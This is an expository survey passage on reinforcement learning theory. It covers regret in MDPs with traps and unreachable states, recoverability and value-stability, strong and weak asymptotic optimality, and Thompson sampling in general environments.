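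An environment can have a small bias span and still contain a trap. In the Heaven or Hell environment, the optimal agent earns 1 at every step and its long-run average is 1, so its bias is 0. In the Hell state, the reward and the average are both 0, so the bias is also 0, and so is the span. Bias is measured relative to each state's own long-run average, so it doesn't reflect a permanent drop in that average. Theorems that use the span therefore also assume that the MDP is weakly communicating.

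Unreachable states are common in practice. The taxi problem, a standard test in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, has 500 states, one for each combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination. Fruit and colleagues report that 100 of these can never occur. Because an optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2 has never visited these states, it treats them as if they give the maximum reward and may be reachable, and it keeps trying to reach them. In the experiment by Fruit and colleagues, UCRL2's regret grows linearly even though the problem has no traps.

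Some earlier algorithms avoid this if they are given an upper limit on the bias span, since a paradise that is almost impossible to reach would push the span above that limit. Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, does not need the limit. If by step t it has tried an action in some state more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times without landing in a new state, it treats the unvisited states as unreachable by that action. The threshold rises with t, so TUCRL occasionally treats them as reachable again. Its regret is sublinear, with the diameter of the communicating part in place of D.

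Fruit and colleagues present TUCRL as an algorithm for any finite MDP, but it requires that the agent be able to return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The MDP can therefore contain states the agent can never reach, but not traps it could enter from the starting state. For example, consider a robot that can fall from the kitchen into a cellar it can't leave. The condition fails if the robot starts in the kitchen, but holds if it starts in the cellar, because it then can't reach the rooms upstairs.

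Even this relaxation weakens the regret guarantees an algorithm can have. Fruit and colleagues consider a family of two-state MDPs indexed by ε, the probability that an action takes the agent from its starting state to the other state. The best average reward is 1 if ε is positive, however small, and 1/2 if ε is zero, in which case the agent should stop trying to reach the other state. No finite number of failures shows that ε is zero. Fruit and colleagues prove that an algorithm cannot both learn reasonably fast for every positive ε and have logarithmic regret when ε is zero. TUCRL learns fast, so when some states are unreachable, its regret keeps growing like √T, in jumps that come further and further apart.

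### Recent results and what they still assume

The bounds so far hold for the worst MDP of a given size. In a single fixed MDP, regret can grow as slowly as log T, and the aim is then to find the smallest achievable constant in front of the logarithm. Researchers had known this constant for ergodic MDPs since the 1990s. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* extends the theory to communicating ones. It proves that if an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in all the MDPs considered, its regret in an MDP M must be at least about K(M) log T. To achieve this constant, an agent has to explore suboptimal regions about log T times and visit every optimal region even more often, including regions it could skip and still act optimally. Computing K(M) is very hard in general.

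Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, then gives an algorithm that achieves this constant in every communicating MDP. This settles the leading term of the regret, assuming the MDP has finitely many states and actions and a finite diameter.

*Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* addresses a different weakness. Algorithms like UCRL2 change policy only when some visit count has doubled, so when they retest an inferior policy late in a run, they may follow it for a very long time. The paper introduces a new rule for ending these periods, which makes the loss during each one grow only logarithmically with its length. The proof covers ergodic MDPs, and communicating MDPs if the agent knows beforehand which transitions are possible.

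Zamir and colleagues study how long an agent must run before an optimal regret bound applies. A 2024 algorithm has the best possible worst-case rate, but only once T is at least $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$, where the span $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$ measures how much reward a mistake can lose. With ten states, ten actions and a span of 1, that is 10⁶⁰ steps. Their own algorithm, if given the span, needs about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that an agent that does not know the span in advance unavoidably has an extra regret term that grows with the square of the span. For an agent that knows the span, this term grows only in proportion to it.

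For average reward, Zamir and colleagues still assume a weakly communicating MDP. So does *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), which studies how many samples an agent needs to find a good policy using a simulator. All this work has made the bounds much sharper without extending them to environments with traps.

### Recoverability

Diameter and bias span presuppose states to which an agent can return, and a general environment need not have any. Leike and colleagues therefore state their assumption in terms of value. An environment ν is *recoverable* if

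$$\sup_\pi \left| \mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi_\nu^*}\left[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\right] - \mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi}\left[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\right] \right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The expectation on the left averages the optimal value $V_\nu^*$ over histories generated by the optimal policy $\pi_\nu^*$. The one on the right averages it over histories generated by some other policy π, which the agent follows until step t before switching to the optimal policy. Both agents behave optimally from step t on, so any difference between the expectations comes from what happened before then.

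For each t, the supremum picks out the most damaging π. A policy may enter Hell at step 1, in which case the damage counts at every later step, or it may make no mistake until just before step t, when there is no time left to recover. Both kinds of damage have to become negligible as t grows.

The absolute value is needed because the optimal policy may end up worse off than another policy. In the earlier example, the optimal policy for an agent with γ = 0.99 is to take a reward of 1 for 300 steps and 0 ever after, instead of 1/2 forever. From step 301 on, the agent that followed this policy has a value of 0, while an agent that had chosen the other option would have a value of 1/2, so the environment is not recoverable.

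### A ten-step climb

A small example shows how much depends on the discount. A robot works on a plateau and earns 1 at every step. If it steps off the edge, it slides to the bottom, and the climb back takes 10 steps without reward. The worst policy for a given t puts the robot at the bottom just before step t. From there it earns nothing for 10 steps and 1 at every step after that, so its value is $\Gamma_{t+10}/\Gamma_t$, the share of the remaining discount weight that lies beyond the climb. On the plateau it would have been 1. The loss is therefore

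$$1 - \frac{\Gamma_{t+10}}{\Gamma_t}.$$

With geometric discounting this is $1 - \gamma^{10}$, which does not depend on t. With γ = 0.9 it is about 0.65 at every date, so the environment is not recoverable. A more patient agent loses less, but its loss doesn't shrink over time either.

Leike and colleagues suggest another discount function, $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, for which $\Gamma_t$ is about $2e^{-\sqrt{t}}$. The loss is then about $1 - e^{-(\sqrt{t+10}-\sqrt{t})}$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows.

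| Discount weights | Loss at t = 100 | Loss at t = 10,000 | Loss at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The climb always takes 10 steps, but the agent looks further ahead over time. For a tolerance of 0.05, its effective horizon grows from about 69 steps at t = 100 to about 609 at t = 10,000, so the ten lost steps become a smaller fraction of it. Leike and colleagues note that the same holds for every weakly communicating partially observable MDP with finitely many states, provided the effective horizon grows without limit. With geometric discounting, recovery would have to keep getting faster, unless mistakes have no lasting effects, as in a bandit.

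Recoverability is therefore a property of an environment and a discount function together. The plateau is recoverable for one agent and not for another, although both lose the same 10 units when they fall. The plateau also isn't a trap by Kosoy's criterion, so an environment can be free of traps and still not be recoverable. Heaven or Hell isn't recoverable under any discount, since the loss there is always 1. A designer can't freely choose a discount to make an environment recoverable, because the discount also determines the agent's objective. Leike and colleagues need recoverability for their theorem that good long-run behaviour implies sublinear regret.

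### Value-stable environments

Eight years earlier, Ryabko and Hutter had proposed a condition without discounting, judging an agent by its long-run average reward. They call an environment *recoverable* if, after any finite history, some policy can still bring the average back up to the best possible level, repeatedly if not permanently. They call it *value-stable* if, in addition, catching up loses little reward.

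They explain the second condition with two people. Person A takes k possibly bad actions before realising how the environment works, while person B acts optimally from the beginning. After that realisation, A must be able to keep up with B except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. More exactly, the probability that A falls behind by more than d(k, ε) + nε over the next n steps must shrink fast enough with n that its sum over all n is finite, where d(k, ε)/k goes to zero as k grows. The bounds on this probability must not depend on what happened before.

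To see why recovery speed matters, suppose the plateau's slope gets longer over time, so that a robot that falls at step k needs k steps to climb back. If it has earned 1 at nearly every step and falls at step 1,000,000, it gets back at step 2,000,000 with an average reward of about 1/2. The average then rises towards 1 until the next fall. A learning agent may have to keep testing whether another action is better, and if every test can halve its average, the average never converges.

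Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, one policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. The policy acts on its current hypothesis and occasionally tests another that predicts a higher average, until it either obtains that average or finds that the data contradict the hypothesis. A test may be a mistake, but the reward lost to each one, divided by the time elapsed, tends to zero. They also prove that if the environments are only recoverable, as they define the term, one policy can still come arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, but its average may keep falling in between.

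Their conditions and that of Leike and colleagues do not coincide, as different slopes show. The last column uses the discount weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$.

| Time to climb back after a fall at step k | Recoverable (Ryabko and Hutter) | Value-stable | Recoverable (Leike and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| √k steps | yes | yes | no, the loss stays near 0.39 |
| k steps | yes | no | no |
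| for ever | no | no | no |

If the climb takes √k steps, the time lost is negligible compared with the agent's age but not compared with its effective horizon, which also grows like √t.

All communicating MDPs are value-stable, because the agent can catch up in about D steps no matter how long it has acted badly. For environments where the agent can't always recover from its mistakes, Ryabko and Hutter define a weaker target, the worst-case optimal value, which is the best average reward still available after the worst possible history. In Heaven or Hell this value is zero, and every policy achieves it.

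## Strong and weak asymptotic optimality, and what no agent can achieve

The worst-case optimal value allows for traps by assuming that the agent has already had the worst possible history. A less drastic approach starts from the agent's actual history and compares, at each step, how well the best policy could do from there with how well the agent will do. The agent is *asymptotically optimal* if the difference shrinks to zero. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes this as a comparison with the optimal policy "put in the same situation". The definition has to use a limit because the time an agent needs to learn depends on the environment, and no single deadline suits every environment.

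### Three definitions

Let $\Delta_t$ be the gap between the two values in the true environment μ, just before step t:

$$\Delta_t = V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

Both values are measured from the history $h_{<t}$ that the agent's own policy π has produced in μ, and the gap between them lies between 0 and 1. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced the strong and weak versions of the standard, and Leike and colleagues added a version for expected gaps. In each version, a single policy must meet the requirement in every environment in the class.

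| Asymptotic optimality | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong | $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| Weak | $\frac{1}{t}(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_t) \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$ |

Optimality in mean is equivalent to the condition that, for any ε > 0, the probability that the gap at step t exceeds ε goes to zero as t grows. This resembles a PAC guarantee, except that it gives no rate.

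A strongly optimal policy is also optimal in the other two senses. If the gap goes to zero, so does its running average, and because the gap never exceeds 1, so does its expected size. Neither of those two senses implies the other, which can be shown using a bandit with one lever that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0.

Leike and colleagues consider an agent that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good lever otherwise. With γ = 0.99, its gap at each of those steps is at least 0.01, however late the step. Nothing here is random, so the expected gap equals the gap, and the agent is not optimal in mean, but it is weakly optimal. Each bad pull adds at most 1 to the sum of the gaps, and there are only 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, so the average gap by then is at most about 0.00002.

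For the reverse case, suppose time is divided into blocks, with block n running from step $2^n$ to just before step $2^{n+1}$. At the start of block n, the agent decides at random, with probability 1/n, to pull the bad lever throughout the block. The expected gap falls roughly like 1/n, so the agent is optimal in mean. But the sum of 1/n over all blocks is infinite, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad blocks. Each block is about as long as all the time before it, so each bad block brings the running average of the gap back to about 1/2 or more, and the agent is not weakly optimal.

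Both notions thus permit infinitely many serious mistakes. Weak optimality limits the share of time these mistakes take up, and optimality in mean limits their probability. Lattimore and Hutter believe that an agent cannot learn the true environment unless it is allowed some such mistakes. They could have allowed only about log n serious mistakes in n steps, but chose the most lenient version that still made sense to them, and even that was too strict for some discount functions.

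### An agent in a trap counts as optimal

In the version of Heaven or Hell where only the first action matters, an agent that opens with the wrong action has a gap of 1 at step 1 and 0 from then on, because even the best policy earns nothing in Hell. An agent that opens with the right action has a gap of 0 at every step. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in this pair of environments, although no policy has sublinear regret in both.

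When Lattimore and Hutter introduced the definitions, they pointed out that an agent may steer itself into an inescapable "hell" state, after which its policy coincides with the optimal one. They thought that learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments could not in general avoid this problem, and noted that it also affects PAC algorithms for MDPs.

One defense of the standard is that it measures learning and leaves out luck, as does counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward. If two identical robots each choose between two unmarked doors, and only one picks the door to a cellar with no way out, a test of their program should arguably give both the same score.

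This defence applies only to mistakes the agent could not have avoided, but an agent can also meet the standard after a careless mistake. If a sign over one of the doors reads "cellar", a robot that ignores it and falls in still has a gap of zero from then on.

Leike instead argues for asymptotic optimality on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. Sublinear regret is impossible in general environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Bayes-optimality depends on the choice of prior. Asymptotic optimality is the only one of these notions that is achievable, nontrivial and independent of a prior. In recoverable environments, asymptotic optimality in mean also implies sublinear regret under mild conditions on the discount.

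Leike nevertheless advises caution about the standard, because it gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* adds that the standard ignores any finite initial stretch of time, so an optimal agent can delay useful action for any finite number of steps. Discounting, by contrast, gives the earliest steps the most weight. At γ = 0.99, an agent that does nothing useful for its first 1,000 steps has wasted all but about 1/23,000 of its initial discount weight, yet it can still be strongly asymptotically optimal.

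### The twin environment

Lattimore and Hutter proved that even this lenient standard is often hard to meet for the class of all deterministic computable environments. In these environments, a computer program calculates each observation and reward from the history and the latest action, without randomness. They left out random environments for simplicity, but the negative results also hold for any larger class, since a policy has to succeed in every environment in the class. The policies they consider are also deterministic, so each history leads to exactly one action.

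The first part of their theorem is that, for any computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class. The proof supposes that some policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal, then constructs an environment in which π fails.

The argument begins with a simple environment where the agent can go up for a reward of 1/2 or down for a reward of 0. The best policy always goes up and has a value of 1/2. The value of π must approach 1/2, but π may still go down occasionally to check whether anything has changed. To bound how long these checks can last, let a quarter-horizon be the shortest stretch of steps that carries more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight, which is 29 steps when γ = 0.99. If π goes down for a whole quarter-horizon, it receives no reward on more than a quarter of the weight and at most 1/2 on the rest, so its value at the start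 of the stretch is below 3/8, more than 1/8 short of the optimal value. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can have a gap that large only finitely often, so after some time T, π never again goes down for a whole quarter-horizon.

The second environment is identical to the first before T. After T, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down still gives 0 until the agent goes down for a whole quarter-horizon. From the last step of that stretch on, down always gives 1. The policy π never receives this reward. The two environments give the same rewards until the agent completes such a stretch, and π responds to the same history with the same action, so it behaves in the second environment as it did in the first. Its value therefore stays at or below 1/2.

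A policy that goes down from now on does better. With γ = 0.99, it earns nothing for 28 steps and 1 at every step after that, so its value is $0.99^{28}$, or about 0.75. For any discount function in the theorem, the value is at least 3/4. So the gap of π is at least 1/4 at every step after T.

The second environment belongs to the class because a program can include T as a constant. T need not be computable from π, so the proof also covers uncomputable policies.

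Neither environment contains a trap. The agent could start collecting the reward of 1 at any time by going down for 29 steps, and no earlier action makes this harder. Strong optimality fails here because a deterministic policy that achieves it in the first environment must eventually give up long explorations, and then it cannot notice later changes.

The proof also requires an infinite class of environments, because it needs a twin for every possible T. A finite class of such twins has a latest date of change, and an agent that has explored once after that date can safely stop. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves asymptotic optimality for optimistic agents in finite classes of arbitrary environments. The result extends to compact classes, which may be infinite but can be approximated to any desired accuracy by finitely many of their members. For deterministic environments,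 the paper also bounds the number of steps at which the agent falls short of optimal by more than a given amount.

Kim and Lee cite Lattimore and Hutter's result in a stronger form, that no deterministic policy can keep its gap within ε in the long run for any ε below 1/4. The 2011 proof as written establishes this only for ε below 1/8, because a policy that is allowed to fall short by more than 1/8 can keep making quarter-horizon checks in the first environment forever, and would therefore find the reward in the second.

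### A world that always pays for the other action

Weak optimality allows the agent to keep exploring, which removes the contradiction. The second part of the theorem is that no computable policy can achieve even weak optimality, under any discount function. If π is computable, a program can predict its next action, so the environment can give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent then always receives 0, although a reward of 1 is available at every step. Its gap is always 1, and so is the running average of the gap.

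Lattimore and Hutter don't claim this argument as original, and it follows earlier work by Shane Legg. It doesn't apply to incomputable policies, because an environment that has to predict an incomputable policy is itself incomputable and so falls outside the class.

They also doubt that it matters much in practice, because the hostile environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats and the world is not usually designed to frustrate one particular agent. An exception is an environment containing another learning agent, where each agent might gain by becoming complex enough to predict the other. A computable policy might also succeed in a very large class of environments that excludes the hostile ones. Leike later describes a weakly optimal agent that is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess of the agent's next action and will eventually settle on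 the right one, but there is no way to tell when it has.

### A horizon that grows with age

In the third part of the theorem the obstacle is how far ahead the agent looks. With the discount weights

$$\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)},$$

the weight remaining from step t on is $\Gamma_t = 1/t$. Half of it lies between step t and step 2t. At step 1,000, the agent gives the next 1,000 steps as much weight as all later ones together, and at step 1,000,000 the same is true of the next million. No deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class under this discount.

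The proof again uses two environments with the actions up and down. In the first, up gives reward 1/2 and down gives 1/4. Suppose the agent goes down at every step from t to 2t. During the first half of that stretch its value is below 7/16, so its gap is more than 1/16. That half is a quarter of the first 2t steps, so the average gap up to step 2t is above 1/64. If this happens for infinitely many t, the average doesn't go to zero. A weakly optimal policy must therefore have a step T after which it never goes down for a whole stretch from t to 2t.

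In the twin environment, an agent that does so after T unlocks a reward of 1 for going down. The policy never unlocks this reward, so its value stays at or below 1/2. Going down from now on has a value of about 5/8, because half the weight falls on steps with a reward of 1/4 and half on steps with a reward of 1. The gap is about 1/8 at every late step, so its running average cannot converge to zero.

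Under geometric discounting, a thorough check takes a fixed number of steps, a negligible part of a long life. Under the discounting considered here, it takes as long as the agent has already lived, so every check does lasting damage to the average. According to Leike, Lattimore extended the result in 2013 to every discount function for which the effective horizon does not become negligible compared with the agent's age.

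### Policies that toss coins

Leike stresses that the first and third parts of the theorem hold only for deterministic policies. For randomised policies, the proof of the first part fails at the step that introduces the time T.

To see why, suppose that at each step t in the up/down environment, the agent independently goes down with probability $t^{-1/29}$. This probability goes to zero, and the gap goes to zero with it. But the chance of 29 downs in a row starting at step t is about 1/t. These chances sum to infinity over all t, so with probability 1 the agent completes infinitely many such runs, and in the twin environment it would find the reward. The gap shrinks very slowly, since the probability of going down is still 0.62 at step 1,000,000 and falls to 0.1 only at step $10^{29}$.

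A run of 29 downs in the first environment loses the agent 14.5 units of reward, whether or not it planned the run. The value of a deterministic policy already includes the full loss from a run it is about to make, while the value of a randomised policy weights that loss by the run's small probability. This keeps the gap small only if the agent decides afresh at every step. If a single coin toss committed it to all 29 downs, the rest would be certain after the first, and the gap would jump to about 0.12.

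In 2016 Leike and colleagues still considered it an open question whether a randomised policy could be strongly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) answered it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with an agent called Inq, which is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided its horizon stays bounded. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI explores at a constant rate and comes within any chosen ε of strong optimality, given an assumption about what it can predict. The third part of the theorem also does not apply to randomised policies if the standard is optimality in mean, which Thompson sampling achieves under any discount.

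### Exploring in bursts

Lattimore and Hutter's positive result also relies on randomness. They describe an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment under geometric discounting.

The agent has a list of all the environments in the class. Its model is the first one consistent with its history, and it normally follows the optimal policy for that model. At each step k, it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/k. The burst lasts about log k steps, during which the agent ignores the model and chooses each action by tossing a coin.

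The proof first shows that after some finite time the agent keeps one model forever. The agent only moves down the list, because a model that has made a wrong prediction stays refuted, and it never moves past the true environment. The final model need not be the true environment, but it never makes a wrong prediction about anything the agent sees.

Suppose the final model still led to bad behaviour. The average gap would then not go to zero, and the gap would be large at a substantial share of all steps. With probability 1, infinitely many bursts would start at such steps. Under geometric discounting the effective horizon is a fixed number of steps h, and the bursts eventually become longer than that. In each of these longer bursts, the coin tosses have a chance of about $2^{-h}$ of matching the truly optimal policy's actions over the whole horizon. Since there are infinitely many such bursts,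 a match would eventually occur. The agent would then see results that contradict its model, which cannot happen with a model it keeps for ever.

The agent spends about $(\ln n)^2/2$ of its first $n$ steps exploring, or roughly 100 of the first million. This fraction shrinks to zero, so exploration has no effect on the average gap in the limit. However, the gap itself becomes large again whenever a long burst of exploration begins, so the agent is weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal.

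The bursts of exploration have to keep growing, because a reward can lie beyond any fixed number of steps. In Leike's example, a safe action gives a small reward at every step, and another action leads to a reward of 1 only if the agent keeps taking it for an entire effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.05, the safe action gives 0.025 per step and the path to the larger reward takes 299 steps. The path's value is about 0.05, twice that of the safe action. The path may open at any time, and a shorter attempt does not reveal whether it has. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to explore for an entire effective horizon infinitely often.

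The same numbers show that the guarantee puts little constraint on the agent's performance over any real span of time. The 2011 agent's bursts reach 299 steps at about step $10^{130}$, and each then has about a $10^{-90}$ chance of following the right path to the end. The agent starts only about ln n bursts in its first n steps, so it would need until about step $e^{10^{90}}$ to make $10^{90}$ attempts. Many environments are far easier than this one, but the theorem covers them all without giving a rate for any.

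No computer can run the agent on the full class, even with a source of random numbers, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. Given random numbers, the agent is computable on smaller classes that a program can list. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. They also expect the result to extend to discount functions whose horizon grows no faster than log t, if the bursts grow with the horizon.

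The class of all deterministic computable environments includes many with traps, and the theorem holds in those too. Consider Kosoy's version of Heaven or Hell, in which action a gives reward 1 at every step, but taking b even once leads to reward 0 for ever. Suppose the agent's model correctly predicts all this. The agent then chooses a whenever it consults the model, but during a burst it picks a or b with equal probability. There are infinitely many bursts, so with probability 1 it eventually takes b. From the next step on, its gap is zero, as the theorem requires.

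## Thompson sampling in general environments

Lattimore and Hutter's agent explores by tossing a coin at every step, so it almost never follows a long path to its end. Thompson sampling instead carries out whole plans, each optimal for some environment the agent considers possible. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for bandits, where it often works well. Leike and colleagues proved that a version of it is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments that contains the true one, whatever the discount.

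### The algorithm

The agent has a prior over the class and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then repeats two steps for ever:

1. Draw an environment ρ at random, where the chance of drawing each environment is its current posterior weight.
2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, where t is the time of the draw.

The designer fixes the tolerances $\varepsilon_t$ in advance as a sequence of positive numbers that decreases to zero. As the tolerance shrinks, the plans get longer. With γ = 0.99 and $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, a draw at step 1,000 commits the agent for 688 steps, and a draw at step 1,000,000 commits it for 1,375.

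In the two-lever example, one reward from the right lever raises the weight of environment A, where the right lever is better, from 1/2 to 2/3. A Bayes-optimal agent would now pull the right lever. A Thompson sampling agent that draws an environment at this point pulls the right lever with probability 2/3 and the left with probability 1/3, and keeps to its choice for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues describe the Bayesian agent as averaging over environments to find the policy that does best on average, and Thompson sampling as averaging over policies. Thompson sampling takes the best policy for each environment and picks one of them at random, even if that policy would be terrible in all the other environments.

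### Why the agent keeps to a plan for one horizon

Ortega and Braun first suggested Thompson sampling for general environments in 2010, with an agent that draws a new sample at every step. They proved that its action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy, but only for finite classes of environments and under two further assumptions that Leike and colleagues consider quite strong. Leike and colleagues instead follow Strens, who suggested for MDPs in 2000 that the agent keep each sample for about as many steps as it needs to plan ahead.

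Suppose the environments in which the 299-step path is open have a total weight of 0.1, and the optimal policy for every other environment turns back. An agent that draws an environment once per horizon follows the path to its end with probability 0.1, whereas one that draws at every step has to draw an environment with an open path 299 times in a row, which has probability $10^{-299}$. Rewards beyond the horizon have almost no effect on the agent's value, so a plan that lasts one horizon is long enough to test almost everything that does affect it.

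*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) discusses the same choice for MDPs that never reset. If the interval between draws is too short, the agent may never learn the optimal policy. If it is too long, the agent wastes time on plans that are poor according to its data. Each change of plan may also lose some reward, so with a fixed interval in an undiscounted problem, these losses can add up to linear regret.

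One remedy is to choose when to draw again based on the data, for example by waiting for a visit count to double, as in UCRL2. Osband and Van Roy show that this breaks a standard argument for Thompson sampling. Given the agent's beliefs, a fresh draw has the same distribution as the true environment, so its expected reward is the same on average. But the errors may not cancel over time if bad draws last longer in some environments than in others. Their counterexample has one state and one action, and the reward is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. The agent draws again after its first reward, or after 1,000 steps if none has come. A draw that underestimates the reward therefore lasts one step, while one that overestimates it lasts 1,000. Over 1,000 steps, the total reward predicted by the drawn environments exceeds what the agent gets by about 250 on average.

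A regret bound published in 2015 relied on the faulty step, and Osband and Van Roy recommend treating the bound as a conjecture. Leike and colleagues' schedule avoids the problem because the discount and the tolerances fix the time of every draw in advance. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) avoids it by using a coin toss at each step, independent of the data, to decide whether to draw again.

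### The proof of optimality in mean

Leike first gives an informal argument that divides the candidate environments into three groups. Environments in the first group have optimal policies that also do well in the true environment μ, so the agent acts well when it draws one of them. Environments in the second group predict more reward than μ can give. If the agent draws one and follows its optimal policy, it receives less reward than predicted, and that environment loses weight. Environments in the third group predict too little reward. Their optimal policies may yield exactly what they predict, so the agent may learn nothing from drawing them. But when the agent draws from the first group, it receives more reward than the third group predicts, and the third group loses weight too.

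The first group always contains μ, whose weight does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing environments from that group. Eventually, only environments in that group have much weight.

Leike notes that this argument is fairly easy to make precise for deterministic environments. In random environments, a disappointing reward may be bad luck, so it is hard to quantify how much one bad plan changes the posterior. The actual proof is therefore structured differently and has four stages.

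**The posterior converges.** If an agent expected its beliefs to shift in a particular direction, it would already have shifted them. In the two-lever example, one pull moves the weight of A from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, with equal probability under the agent's beliefs, so the average is still 1/2. A bounded quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value converges with probability 1. So after some time, a finite set of environments, including μ, has nearly all the weight, and each member keeps a weight of at least some positive number $w_{\min}$.

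**Predictions about the agent's own behaviour become accurate.** Let D(ν, ξ) be the largest difference between the probabilities that ν and the mixture ξ give to any future event, if the agent goes on behaving as Thompson sampling prescribes. Averaging over the posterior gives

$$F(h_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, D(\nu,\xi \mid h_{<t}).$$

A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that the expected value of F goes to zero, so nearly all the weight ends up on environments that assign the same probabilities as μ to what will happen to this agent.

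**Environments that predict similar results for the agent's own behaviour also predict similar results for any plan it might draw.** An environment that keeps a weight of at least $w_{\min}$ has at least that chance of being drawn next, so the agent's behaviour includes that environment's optimal policy some of the time. If two environments differ by $d$ in their predictions for this policy, they therefore differ by at least $w_{\min}^2 d$ in their predictions for the agent. The weight is squared because a horizon that starts in the middle of one plan runs into the next, so the proof allows for two draws. With $w_{\min} = 0.1$, environments that differ by at most 0.0002 in their predictions for the agent differ by at most 0.02 for any plan it might draw.

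**The drawn plan is nearly optimal.** For a small number β, the earlier stages imply that, with high probability, late in the agent's life the value of either environment's optimal policy differs by less than 3β between the drawn environment ρ and the true environment μ. The optimal policy for μ is therefore worth at most 3β less in ρ than in μ. The drawn plan is optimal for ρ, so it is worth at least as much there as that policy. It loses at most another 3β in μ, so the plan the agent follows is within 6β of optimal. Since β can be arbitrarily small, the probability of a gap above any fixed size goes to zero. The gap never exceeds 1, so its expected size also goes to zero.

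The proof does not require the agent to return to an earlier situation. All values start from the history the agent has actually produced, so the theorem applies to environments full of traps just as it does to bandits.

The proof of asymptotic optimality gives no rate of convergence. The time at which the posterior settles and the size of $w_{\min}$ both depend on the history, and no bound covers every environment in the class. The proof also divides by the prior weight of μ, so it doesn't extend to classes with a continuous parameter, such as all bandits with real-valued average payouts, where any single environment has prior probability zero.

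The agent also does not necessarily identify μ. Leike and colleagues point out that the posterior concentrates on environments that the agent cannot distinguish from μ. These environments may differ from μ in the consequences of any action that none of their optimal policies would take.

### Detours that never stop

The gap goes to zero in expectation but not with probability 1. Leike and colleagues show this with an example under geometric discounting. In the basic environment, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and the other starts a detour. After one step on the detour, the agent can turn back, for a total of two steps without reward, or go further, for a total of at least three. For every k, the class also contains an environment that behaves identically until step k, after which the end of the detour leads to a better reward.

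Suppose the agent is in the basic environment. An environment whose path should have opened by now keeps its weight until the agent tries the path. Each draw therefore has a fixed chance of picking that environment, so with probability 1 the agent eventually picks it and takes the detour. The agent finds the path closed, which rules out every environment whose path should have opened by then. Infinitely many environments with later opening dates remain, so the agent will take infinitely many detours.

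After the first step of a detour, turning back has a value of γ/2. The agent goes on, because it has committed to the plan, and its value is at most γ²/2. The gap at that moment is at least

$$\frac{\gamma - \gamma^2}{2},$$

which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99 and 0.045 for γ = 0.9. The detours become rarer as the agent uses up the more probable dates, which is how the expected gap can still go to zero. But each detour causes a gap of at least this size.

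The commitment that makes exploration effective therefore also rules out strong optimality. Leike and colleagues expect that an agent could be strongly optimal if it redrew at every step, under strong assumptions on the discount, but Leike adds that this would be very inefficient in practice.

The 2016 paper leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues incorrectly credit the 2016 paper with a proof of weak optimality when they present their agent Inq in 2019. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues again describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal.

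This is false for some discounts, by an argument that goes beyond these papers. Suppose the discount weights are 1/(k(k+1)) and the agent is in the first of the up/down environments from the third part of Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. In the twin environment, going down from step t to step 2t, for any t after some date, unlocks a higher reward. Suppose also that the class contains a twin for every date. Once its date has passed, a twin keeps its weight until the agent has gone down for such a stretch, so the agent eventually draws it. Once the tolerance is 1/2 or less, a plan under this discount lasts at least as long as the agent has already lived. The agent therefore goes down all the way to step 2t, which raises its average gap above 1/64. There is always another twin to try, so the average gap never converges to zero.

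Under geometric discounting, weak optimality seems likely, provided the tolerances do not shrink extremely fast. One bad plan then takes up a negligible part of a long lifetime. The chance of a bad draw shrinks, and because the agent makes a fresh draw for each plan, the share of bad draws should shrink too. But Leike and colleagues do not prove this, and the most recent use of their theorem does not need it.

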